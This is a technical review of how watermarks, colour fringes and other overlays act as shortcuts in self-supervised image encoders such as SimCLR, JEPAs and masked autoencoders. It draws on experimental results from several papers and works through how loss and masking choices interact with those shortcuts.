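At a higher temperature, an encoder that already uses the mark can lower its loss less by learning objects. If all latents with different codes are at right angles and $\tau$ is 0.2, the scores of the 1,023 negatives add up to 6.9 times the partner's score, so even an encoder that tells every image apart has a loss of 2.07. With a 10-bit mark alone the loss is 2.18, so learning objects could lower it by only about 0.12, compared with 0.69 at a very low temperature.

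### Marks that survive cropping and colour changes

Contrastive methods already defend against some shortcuts by altering the two views at random. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, for instance, so an encoder could match them by colour and ignore the objects. SimCLR therefore changes the colours of each crop.

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of removing alterations from the standard set. Without colour changes, a linear probe's ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.9% to 45.7% for SimCLR and from 71.1% to 60.4% for MoCo. Removing random mirroring lowered accuracy by less than one point for either method. So ordinary photographs contain a strong shortcut even without an overlay, and the standard recipe works partly because its designers knew about that shortcut and disrupted it.

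A watermark that repeats across the whole image appears in every crop. Colour changes alter its tint or contrast but leave its shape intact, because they apply to the whole crop at once. Blurring might remove a fine, faint pattern, but not a broad brightness gradient. To remove a mark reliably, someone has to know it is there and choose an alteration that destroys it.

That alteration can also destroy useful information. *Learning the Unlearned*, a 2024 paper, lists such damage among the proposed causes of feature suppression. Li and colleagues give the example of images with a digit in front of an object. Scrambling the background would help the encoder learn the digit but harm a later task that involves recognising the object.

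### Digits on photographs and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, ran the founding experiments on this competition. They added nine copies of one MNIST handwritten digit image to each ImageNet photograph, at fixed places, before SimCLR made its two views, so that most crops would contain at least part of a copy. They varied the number of different digit images, up to 60,000, to control how well the digit identified a photograph.

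As the number of digit images grew, a linear probe on SimCLR's latents became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet categories. A network trained with ImageNet labels lost almost no accuracy, so the digits did not hide the objects. The trade-off appeared at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected it.

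The formula fits this result at the upper end. Choosing among 60,000 digit images takes 15.9 bits. Each photograph contributes two views, so a batch of 1,024 photographs gives each view 2,047 candidates. At a low temperature, the digit image alone would reduce the loss to about 0.03.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues placed two digits on an empty canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recognised the fixed-size digit.

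| Training | Other digit 20 pixels wide | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| No training | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

The probe recognised the larger digit at least 97.7% of the time in every SimCLR run. SimCLR still reached about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in the picture was not a problem in itself.

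This is evidence that visual prominence can matter. Both digits identify the image equally well, yet the larger one dominates the learned representation. Cropping may be part of the reason, because it can remove the small digit from one of the views, making it a less reliable clue. A lower temperature helped at intermediate sizes, raising accuracy from 24.9% to 88.5% when the other digit was 60 pixels wide, but it only delayed the decline.

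The third dataset matches the calculation most closely. Chen and colleagues added extra channels to each image's red, green and blue ones. Each extra channel held one random bit, copied to every pixel. Cropping and colour changes affected only the ordinary channels, so both views of an image had the same bits.

Adding shared bits quickly lowered probe accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Neither changing the batch size nor using MoCo's stored queue of negatives prevented this. Lowering the temperature helped slightly, but it also reduced accuracy when there were no extra bits.

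Larger batches are a weak remedy. By the formula, each extra bit halves the number of matching negatives, so the batch has to double to restore them. Going from 128 images to 1,024 makes up for only three bits. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

They also tried variants of InfoNCE, which can be split into a term that pulls the views of a pair together and a term that spreads latents out, much like the two terms of a JEPA. The variants replaced the spreading term with others that, like the later SIGReg, compare random projections of the latents with a target distribution. The extra bits disabled these variants too, which suggests that LeJEPA may share the weakness. In preliminary tests, they also disabled BYOL, which uses no negatives. The bits hardly affected a variational autoencoder, which learns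 by reconstructing the image.

These bits are much easier to read than a real watermark because a single pixel reveals all of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. The experiments show how little shared information is needed, but not how hard it can be to see.

### Why a low loss does not rule out suppression

Robinson and colleagues prove that better optimisation need not solve the problem. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if changing the feature's value leaves the distribution of latents unchanged, and distinguishes it if different values always produce non-overlapping sets of latents.

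Their proof covers InfoNCE with an unlimited number of negatives. It assumes that each image is made up of several independent features, each uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the latent sphere. An encoder that copies one feature and ignores the rest meets both conditions of Wang and Isola's theorem, so it minimizes the loss. This is true whichever feature the encoder copies, so for each feature, one optimal encoder distinguishes it and another suppresses it.

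The theorem does not establish which of these encoders training finds. It also doesn't strictly apply to a mark with finitely many versions. Eight logos, for example, cannot spread latents evenly over a sphere, and among unlimited negatives some would always carry the same logo. Chen and colleagues' random bits work as a shortcut because real batches are finite. The theorem therefore covers rich patterns such as fixed noise, while Chen and colleagues' result covers small codes in batches of practical size.

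Robinson and colleagues also looked for the effect in 33 SimCLR encoders, trained with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits on top, those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse. These results agree with the theorem, but seven encoders is a small sample, and correlations across settings don't show the effect of lowering the loss in one model.

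*Masked Swingers*, a 2026 paper on autoencoders, reports a related pattern on ordinary photographs. Across 81 trained encoders, InfoNCE loss was most closely related to accuracy at retrieving pictures of the same object and re-identifying individual animals, while its relationship to accuracy on ImageNet categories was among the weakest. One would expect this from a loss that directly rewards telling individual images apart.

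*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines feature suppression relative to the task. It specifies a family of target features, and a latent that misses any one of them counts as suppressing features.

### Making the comparison harder

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, a 2026 paper on audio embeddings, observes that most remedies change the loss or the choice of negatives and leave the dataset alone. Robinson and colleagues started with two simple changes of this kind. They lowered the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negatives, and sampled negatives that were hard for the encoder to distinguish from $x$.

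Both changes improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Their second theorem explains this. If the image, its partner and all the negatives share the same value of a feature, that feature cannot help to find the partner, and every optimal encoder suppresses it. Hard negatives tend to match the image on the features the encoder already uses, so training on them replaces those features with others. This is desirable when the feature is a watermark, and comparing frames from the same clip, which share the watermark's fixed pattern, is a direct way to achieve it.

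To keep the old features as well as gaining new ones, Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification. It alters latents instead of images. For each image, an adversary moves the partner's latent away from $f(x)$ and the negatives' latents towards it, by at most a distance $\varepsilon$. The most damaging direction always lies along $f(x)$, so no search is necessary. The method simply subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the partner's similarity $s^+$ and adds it to each negative's similarity $s_i^-$:

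$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\ln\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

Training minimises the average of this modified loss and the ordinary one. The ordinary loss preserves the features the encoder already uses, while the modified loss partly cancels them, which encourages the encoder to learn others.

On the images of coloured shapes, the method improved the linear probe's accuracy for colour, shape and texture together, at all three temperatures tested. The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. On ImageNet100, a 100-category version of ImageNet, MoCo's accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On lung scans, the $R^2$ for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

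This would probably not be enough against a mark that identifies nearly every image. Suppose the mark gives the partner a similarity of 1 and every negative a similarity of 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8. At a temperature of 0.05, the partner's score is still nearly nine million times that of each negative, so the modified loss is also close to zero. The features in the coloured-shape images don't pose this difficulty, because ten values amount to only 3.3 bits.

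Another method, from *Learning the Unlearned*, trains in stages so that each stage learns features that earlier ones missed. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) instead uses an adversarial network to alter the images, but this did not improve SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The problem also arises when images are paired with captions. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) finds that contrastive training on such pairs relies mainly on minimal, easily detected shared features.

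### Which solution training finds

If some optimal encoders keep the objects and others don't, the training procedure must determine which kind is learned. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute the outcome to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* They measure simplicity by the size of the weights, and analyse linear encoders trained with a variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to handle mathematically.

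One theorem covers latents with too few dimensions to hold all the features. Some encoders with the lowest loss still record the feature that determines an image's category. But the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most strongly in the image, and drops the category feature if it is not among them. This helps to explain why the larger of two digits dominates the representation. A faint watermark would be among the first features dropped, so the theorem gives no reason to worry about one.

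Their other theorem is closer to the case of fixed noise. It covers data with so many possible irrelevant features that almost every image has its own. The random alterations leave that feature untouched but slightly disturb the category feature. The encoder with the smallest weights then ignores the category feature completely, however many dimensions the latent has. The theorem treats the strength of each feature as a constant and sets no minimum for the irrelevant ones. The result depends on the irrelevant feature identifying the image and surviving the alterations better than the useful one does.

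Xue and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' random bits to test how latent size affects suppression. On MNIST, larger latents reduced suppression with 5 or 10 bits, but they cite the 15-bit case as one that a larger latent does not fix. On CIFAR-10 with two random bits, making the network 32 times as wide raised accuracy on the finer categories from 34.38% to 76.69%. With one random bit on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 11.67% to 38.51%. Wider networks usually do better on clean images too, so only part of these gains may come from reduced suppression.

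The paper therefore recommends larger latents and better alterations. A third option is to add a loss based on category labels. This raised accuracy on MNIST with random bits from 61.21% to 79.37%, but the training is then no longer self-supervised.

Li and colleagues instead blame the shape of the loss. The best encoder for a small latent has to discard some information. Appending zeros to every latent it produces leaves all similarities unchanged, so the loss stays the same and its gradient remains zero. In the larger latent, this encoder is therefore at either a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. They also calculate that the best possible loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so an encoder stuck using about that many could lower its loss only slightly by escaping.

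The proof doesn't show that training gets stuck, since gradient descent can often leave a saddle point. Their experiment is stronger evidence of what happens in practice. When digits were placed in front of photographs, SimCLR's accuracy on the digits was 16.0% with 512 dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' result for features that identify nearly every image.

### Adding a task that needs the whole image

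The variational autoencoder's success with random bits suggests combining contrastive learning with reconstruction, which Li and colleagues do by adding masked reconstruction. If the latent omits the digit, the decoder gets the digit's pixels wrong, so the reconstruction loss stays high even if the contrastive loss is low. Li and colleagues train on masked reconstruction alone at first, then add the contrastive loss.

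The digit experiment gives the clearest result. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on frozen encoders, with chance at about 10% for the digits.

| Training | Digit | Background object |
|---|---:|---:|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Contrastive loss with reconstruction | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Labels for both | 93.0% | 54.5% |

Reconstruction recovered the digit while lowering accuracy on the background by only one to three points. The effect was smaller on photographs of faces, where accuracy was higher than SimCLR's for gender (87.2% versus 78.1%) and age (50.0% versus 43.9%), but slightly lower for ethnicity.

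On ImageNet with the full set of alterations, the combined method reached 71.0% and MoCo 71.1%. When cropping was the only alteration, the combined method reached 64.1% and MoCo 59.0%. Adding reconstruction thus helps when the alterations leave shortcuts in place. Reconstructing missing parts without the contrastive loss gave only 43.7%, so reconstruction could not replace contrastive learning here.

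Pixel reconstruction suits images with faint overlays because the overlays add very little to the pixel error. It would be less suitable if the faint content were what mattered.

### Corner patches and zero-flow encoders

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, tested the effect of added marks by giving each image its own patch of random colours in the top-left corner. The patch was 10 by 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 by 32, and covered a ninth of the image in the larger datasets. The random crops kept at least 80% of the image's area, so some of the patch would remain even if it was added before cropping.

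Each patch contains 300 independent random values, so it is practically unique. As the formula predicts, SimCLR's loss on CIFAR-10 quickly dropped to nearly zero with the patches added, while it fell much more slowly without them.

Wang and colleagues compared SimCLR with a masked autoencoder (MAE) and with their own method, the zero-flow encoder. The accuracy columns show linear-probe results, and the last two columns show the squared error when a decoder reconstructs the image from the latent. The clean figures are calculated from the changes they report.

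| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patches | Error, clean | Error, patches |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 70.23% | 10.00% | 0.0464 | 0.0674 |
| STL-10 | MAE | 55.49% | 56.14% | 0.0246 | 0.0245 |
| STL-10 | Zero-flow | 49.80% | 52.21% | 0.0259 | 0.0256 |
| TinyImageNet | SimCLR | 31.13% | 0.50% | 0.0491 | 0.0758 |
| TinyImageNet | MAE | 18.99% | 18.75% | 0.0312 | 0.0305 |
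| TinyImageNet | Zero-flow | 16.10% | 16.60% | 0.0285 | 0.0290 |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 15.28% | 0.10% | 0.0239 | 0.0600 |
| ImageNet | MAE | 8.3% | 8.1% | 0.0202 | 0.0177 |
| ImageNet | Zero-flow | 6.19% | 7.01% | 0.0164 | 0.0161 |

SimCLR was clearly the best method on clean images but useless on images with patches, while the zero-flow method and the MAE hardly changed. All the ImageNet figures are low because the encoders are small. SimCLR and the zero-flow method used the same encoder with three convolutional layers, so the difference between them comes from the training. The MAE is less directly comparable because it used a transformer and a different training schedule.

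SimCLR's scores with patches are exactly at chance level for 10, 200 and 1,000 categories. A probe gets such scores if it assigns every test image to the same category. Even untrained networks usually do a little better, as they did in Chen and colleagues' digit experiment, so something beyond ordinary suppression may have contributed. The description of the MAE probe specifies test images without patches. If the SimCLR probe was also tested on such images but trained on images with patches, the mismatch itself could have lowered its accuracy. The reconstructions are firmer evidence because they use unseen images with patches, and the decoder recovered little from SimCLR's latents except the patch.

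The zero-flow method has a stricter goal than identifying the partner. The latent of one view should contain everything in that view that helps to predict the other. To test this, it uses a fact about pairs of random draws. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from two distributions, and consider the average difference between them given their midpoint:

$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[X'-X \;\middle|\; \tfrac{X+X'}{2}=z\right].$$

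If the distributions are identical, swapping the draws changes the sign of the difference but not the midpoint, so $v$ is zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. They then compare one view's distribution given all of the other view with its distribution given only the other view's latent. If the latent has lost relevant information, the two distributions differ and $v$ is not zero. A second network estimates $v$, and training adjusts the encoder to make $v$ small.

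A patch alone cannot satisfy this objective, because the partner's scene would remain uncertain. The zero-flow encoder records the patch, as its reconstructions show, but it also records the scene. The guarantee assumes that the loss reaches zero, which a small latent may not allow. If the loss stays above zero, the size of the errors matters. Because $v$ is measured in pixels, errors in large parts of the scene add more to the loss than errors in a faint mark. This may be why the method behaves so much like the MAE.

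This test also favors the MAE because the visible part of a random patch gives no information about the hidden part, so encoding the patch doesn't help with reconstruction. With a real watermark that recurs across many images, a visible piece would help the decoder fill in the rest, so training would somewhat favor encoding the watermark alongside the scene.

These patches are also conspicuous, so the results show what happens when a mark is perfectly shared between views but give little evidence about whether a faint one would have the same effect. As with a JEPA, brightness should matter only if it affects how reliably the encoder can read the mark, but Wang and colleagues did not dim the patches to check. They also did not redraw the patch for each view to separate the effect of sharing it from the effect of covering a ninth of the image.

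## Encoders trained on parts of a single image

An overlay can also act as a shortcut when an encoder is trained on single images rather than on video or two views of a photograph. Some methods cut up or rotate an image and train the encoder to work out the original arrangement. Others hide part of the image and train the encoder to help fill it in. A watermark can make both tasks easier, though the kind that helps may depend on the task.

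### Colour fringes that reveal position

Before contrastive learning became popular, researchers often trained encoders on tasks whose answers a computer can generate automatically. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut two patches of 96 by 96 pixels from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They expected that placing a cat's ear relative to its eye would require some knowledge of cats.

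The network could solve the task without any such knowledge by matching lines and textures that continue from one patch to the next, so the researchers left a gap of 48 pixels between patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. The network still found another shortcut. When the researchers searched for patches with similar latents, some matches showed unrelated things but came from the same place in their photographs.

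The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel towards the centre of the image relative to red and blue, leaving thin green and magenta fringes along edges. Because the fringes depend on where a patch lies relative to the lens, the network could locate each patch separately and then compare the two locations.

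To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images lowers any predictor's error, so a fairer comparison is with the same test after the fringes were removed, where the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321.

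They removed the fringes by treating each pixel's red, green and blue values as a vector $p$ and subtracting the part that lies along the green–magenta direction $a = (-1, 2, -1)$:

$$p' = p - \frac{a\cdot p}{6}\,a.$$

A slightly green pixel (100, 130, 100) becomes a grey one (110, 110, 110). The photographs look almost unchanged, which shows how faint the signal was. Deleting two of the three colour channels at random worked about as well. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs only the colour information, and notes that the fringes are an imperfect cue because they differ between lenses.

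Much newer encoders also pick up traces of the camera, but in this puzzle those traces directly supplied the answer. Unlike a fixed pattern in video, a fringe helps because it varies across the image, and it does so in much the same way in many images.

### Jigsaws and rotated photographs

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, measured how much harm such shortcuts do. They cut nine tiles from a photograph, shuffled them into one of up to 1,000 preset orders, and trained a network to identify the order. To block shortcuts, they left random gaps between the tiles, gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted each tile's colour channels by up to two pixels. To measure the effect of each remedy, they left out one at a time.

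| Training | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---:|---:|
| All remedies | 88 | 52.6 |
| No gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| No matching of brightness and contrast | 90 | 43.5 |
| No shifting of colour channels | 89 | 51.1 |

Each omission made the puzzle easier and the encoder worse, but the puzzle score is a poor guide to how much worse. Leaving out the matching of brightness and contrast raised puzzle accuracy by only 2 points but lowered the detection score by 9.1 points, the largest drop of the three. The detection scores were measured after fine-tuning on labelled images, so further training with labels did not recover the loss.

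A simpler puzzle trains the network to recognise whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) presents quarter turns as an advantage because a computer can make them by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which doesn't leave the detectable traces that resizing would.

That is a good argument about traces of the rotation itself, but it doesn't cover marks already in the photograph. A caption along the bottom edge runs up the side after a quarter turn. A channel logo in the same corner of every image is useless in contrastive learning but an ideal shortcut for predicting rotation, because the corner where it ends up reveals the angle and the network has only one logo to learn.

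### A lens that hides the answer

All of these remedies depended on a researcher noticing the shortcut. Minderer and colleagues tried to automate the search in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They assumed that the features an encoder exploits first are also the ones an adversary can most easily disrupt.

Their adversary is a small network, the lens $L$, which takes in an image and outputs a slightly altered version of it. The encoder $F$ receives the altered image. For an image $x$ whose puzzle has the answer $y$, the encoder minimises the ordinary puzzle loss $\ell(F(L(x)), y)$, while the lens minimises

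$$-\ell\big(F(L(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert x - L(x)\rVert^2.$$

The left-hand term is lower when the puzzle is harder for the encoder, and the right-hand term penalises changes to the pixels. A large $\lambda$ therefore allows only small changes. The lens and the encoder train at the same time. In a variant for puzzles with a fixed list of answers, the lens pushes the encoder towards the answer to which the encoder currently assigns the lowest probability.

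The lens has no way of telling a watermark from a dog's eyes, which also show which way up a photograph is. Minderer and colleagues therefore define shortcuts purely by how easily they solve the puzzle, and try to keep them as well as the features that replace them. In most of their experiments the encoder trains on both the altered and the original images. A probe then receives the latents of both versions side by side. (For a fair comparison, the probe on an encoder trained without the lens receives two copies of its latent.)

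The first experiments added shortcuts on purpose to the rotation-prediction task on CIFAR-10. A tiny arrow in the corner of each image reduced a linear probe's accuracy from 81.8% to 17.8%, and a shift between the colour channels reduced it to 19.3%. With the lens, accuracy recovered to 76.8% for the arrow and 73.5% for the colour shift.

The larger experiments trained encoders on ImageNet with the three puzzles above and a fourth, Exemplar, which requires matching altered copies of the same image. The probes predicted either ImageNet categories or the type of place in Places205, a collection of scene photographs. The table also includes a standard adversarial method without a lens, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the puzzle harder.

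| Puzzle | ImageNet, no adversary | Pixel nudges | Lens | Places205, no adversary | Pixel nudges | Lens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Exemplar | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Relative position | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 40.9% |

The lens helped in every case, adding 1.2 to 3.7 points with the hand-made remedies still in place. But on ImageNet the pixel nudges achieved two-fifths to nine-tenths of the lens's gain, so much of the benefit may come from making training harder in general rather than from finding particular shortcuts. The case for the lens is stronger on Places205, where the nudges made two of the four encoders worse.

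Subtracting the lens's output from its input shows what it removed:

- For rotation, it altered the heads and feet of animals, along with text and watermarks. It made many of its changes in the corners, where logos often sit.
- For Exemplar, it changed the colour of the whole image.
- For relative position, it mainly altered the colour fringes at sharp edges, the same cue that Doersch and colleagues had found by accident.
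- For jigsaws, it changed colours towards the borders of the image and blurred edges in brightness.

The lens made it unnecessary to delete colour channels at random. Matching the patches' colours was still necessary, probably because recolouring a whole patch incurs a large pixel penalty. If so, the lens should work well on faint or small overlays, which it can erase with only a small penalty.

The test closest to real overlays used a million frames from YouTube videos, which contain more logos, credits and black bars than ImageNet does. Training on the rotation puzzle with these frames instead of ImageNet lowered the probe's accuracy. The lens recovered about half of the loss on ImageNet categories and nearly all of it on Places205. It also altered overlaid text more strongly after training on video frames. Random video frames are often less informative than ImageNet images, so the experiment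 doesn't show how much of the loss was due to text.

The lens didn't improve SimCLR on ImageNet, but it raised SimCLR's average score after fine-tuning from 48.8 to 51.5 on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks. Nearly all the improvement came from specialised images and tasks about scene structure, while the score on natural photographs fell slightly.

### Extending a pattern into the hidden patches

These puzzles are now mainly of historical interest because masked reconstruction and JEPAs, which predict the content of hidden patches from visible ones, produce much better encoders.

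Suppose one of eight faint logos repeats across the whole of each photograph. Any reasonably large visible area shows which logo it is. The predictor also receives the position of each hidden patch, so it can work out which piece of the logo belongs there. The patches of an image are then like the frames of a video clip, because the visible and hidden patches share a logo that varies between images.

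Other overlays are less useful for prediction. If every photograph carries the same logo, the predictor can learn the logo and needs no information about it from the encoder. A one-off mark in a corner doesn't help to predict the rest of the image, which is probably one reason the random patches of Wang and colleagues didn't affect their masked autoencoder.

A faint pattern is harder to read from one image than from a video, where a stationary background doesn't interfere. In a single image, the visible patches show different parts of the scene from the hidden ones, and these differences act as noise. Suppose 76 patches of 256 pixels are visible, the watermark changes each pixel by one grey level, and the scene varies by 50 grey levels independently from pixel to pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is then $\sqrt{76 \times 256}/50$, or 2.8, compared with 22.4 in the video example. This ratio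 is still high enough to identify the watermark's sign about 99.7% of the time. Real scenes vary smoothly, which makes fine patterns easier to separate from the scene and broad ones harder.

### How the shape of the mask affects learning

An image JEPA learns much more about objects when it has to predict large blocks of an image than when it has to predict scattered patches. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) attributes the difference to a shortcut in which the encoder can fill in a small hole from the colours and textures around it, without representing any objects.

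Let $x_C$ be the visible patches, $f$ the encoder, and $t$ the latent of the hidden patches. With the best possible predictor, the squared error is the variance of $t$ that remains once the encoder's output is known, and it has a lower limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\,t \mid f(x_C)\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\,t \mid x_C\,].$$

The encoder reaches this limit as soon as its output contains everything in the visible patches that helps to predict the average of $t$. If blending the surrounding colours is nearly enough to predict that average, the loss does little to make the encoder learn more. A JEPA makes this worse because its targets come from a moving average of the encoder's own weights. If the encoder records only colours and textures, the targets will also contain only those.

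Xie and Alanwar score each mask by how much it hides from this kind of filling-in. A detail that is $s$ pixels across leaves no trace in the visible patches if it lies in an $s$-by-$s$ square that is completely hidden. Their score, written here as $u$, is the weighted share of such squares:

$$u = \sum_{s\,\in\,\{32,\,64,\,128\}} w_s\; \frac{\text{squares of side } s \text{ that touch a target and contain no visible patch}}{\text{squares of side } s \text{ that touch a target}}.$$

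The weights 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46 reflect how much of the detail in natural photographs occurs at each size. A horizontal strip one patch tall is 16 pixels high, so hardly any of these squares fit inside it, however long it is.

They trained JEPAs on ImageNet-100 with eight kinds of mask. Of the 196 patches in each image, 92 were always targets and 76 were visible. They also used the same masks to train encoders that predict pixels instead of latents. The table shows linear-probe accuracy, averaged over two runs.

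| Hidden patches | $u$ | Predicting latents | Predicting pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizontal strips | 0.02 | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Scattered, evenly spaced | 0.02 | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Scattered at random | 0.03 | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve small blocks | 0.10 | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| Whole quadrants | 0.31 | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| One block | 0.35 | 62.9% | 58.3% |

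The strips are the most informative case because they are as contiguous as the blocks and cover the same area, yet did no better than scattered patches. Standard algorithms for repairing damaged photographs, which use no knowledge of objects, also restored strips much better than blocks. So the benefit comes from the depth of the holes, up to a point. Quadrants did worse than smaller blocks, which Xie and Alanwar attribute to too many hidden patches lying far from any visible one.

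Masking random, scattered patches produced latents with plenty of information, but the wrong kind for recognising categories. A probe could reconstruct a patch's colours more accurately from these latents than from those learned with four-block masks, even though the encoder trained with scattered masks was more than 20 points worse at recognition.

The masks in the table differ in many ways besides $u$. In a closer comparison, the researchers drew 16 placements of four blocks for each image and kept either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring one. The highest-scoring placements gave better encoders in all five pairs of runs, by an average of 6.5 points. This comparison doesn't fully isolate $u$ either, because the average distance between hidden and visible patches changed along with it.

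The strongest evidence that the self-made target matters comes from replacing it. Xie and Alanwar froze an encoder already trained with four blocks and used its latents as targets for new encoders. With the usual moving target on the same hardware, random patches gave 42.1% and four blocks gave 61.2%. With the frozen target, they gave 67.3% and 68.8%. Random patches therefore worked badly only when the encoder could make its own targets easy to predict.

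### Large blocks and repeated overlays

Xie and Alanwar did not test overlays, so the following is an inference from their argument. Their score relies on the assumption that only nearby patches help to restore hidden content. A repeated watermark violates this assumption, because one visible copy reveals all the hidden ones, however large the hidden blocks are. Hiding large blocks should therefore not prevent an encoder from using the watermark as a shortcut. It may even make the shortcut more likely, since larger blocks make the scene harder to predict but not the watermark.

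Some of their other results support this reading. For video, they tried hiding whole frames, which makes the holes as large as possible within each frame but leaves similar content visible in neighbouring frames. With 90% of the video hidden, this mask gave 31.3% accuracy at recognising actions, the worst of eight masks, while scattered patches gave 40.6%. On spectrograms, which are images of sound, $u$ did not predict which masks worked best. They think this is because a simple algorithm can copy much of a spectrogram along the time axis under any of the masks. They also mention that image generators leave faint fingerprints that $u$ does not account for.

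The effect may be milder here than in the video experiments, for two reasons. The visible and hidden parts of a photograph share many other properties that are useful for later tasks, such as the lighting and whether the scene is a forest or a kitchen. The JEPAs in this study also had no explicit anti-collapse term, so the argument that training rewards an encoder for amplifying a faint pattern applies less directly.

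A direct test would add a different repeating pattern to each image, with a control in which every patch gets its own pattern. If the pattern is a shortcut, only the repeating version should lower a probe's accuracy, and masking large blocks instead of scattered patches should not restore it. Predicting a frozen encoder's latents might restore accuracy, but only if that encoder had not learned the pattern, since its latents would otherwise encode it.

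### Predicting pixels or predicting latents

Pixel prediction treats faint patterns differently. Suppose the latent can hold only one number and an image has two features, a rippling texture with a pixel variance of 100 and a faint watermark with a pixel variance of 1. The visible patches determine the watermark completely, but the best prediction of the hidden texture has a correlation $r$ of only 0.2 with the true value.

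If the latent holds no information about either feature, the squared pixel error is 101. Encoding a feature reduces this error by $r^2$ times the feature's variance, which is 4 for the texture and 1 for the watermark. The latent prediction error is still $1 - r^2$, regardless of the pixel variance.

| Feature in the latent | Remaining pixel error | Latent prediction error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texture (variance 100, $r = 0.2$) | 97 | 0.96 |
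| Watermark (variance 1, $r = 1$) | 100 | 0 |

Latent prediction therefore favours the watermark, while pixel prediction favours the texture unless the texture's correlation falls below 0.1.

If both features are useless, neither outcome is good, but pixel prediction at least resists the watermark. If the faint feature is instead a small, distant ball, the numbers stay the same, but pixel prediction discards the only useful feature.

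Photographs often contain faint but useful content. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split TinyImageNet images into directions of high and low pixel variance and trained a supervised classifier on each part. Accuracy was 45% on the high-variance part, which contained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on the low-variance part, which contained only 20%. They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance part first, which helps explain why masked autoencoders need such long training.

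However, when an encoder is trained to predict hidden pixels, high variance alone is not enough for a feature to be encoded. Independent noise in each pixel can have a large variance, but the visible pixels carry no information about the hidden noise, so encoding it doesn't reduce the error. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) proves a version of this for linear models. When the amount of noise differs between coordinates, principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of highest variance, can miss the underlying structure, while predicting hidden parts recovers some of it.

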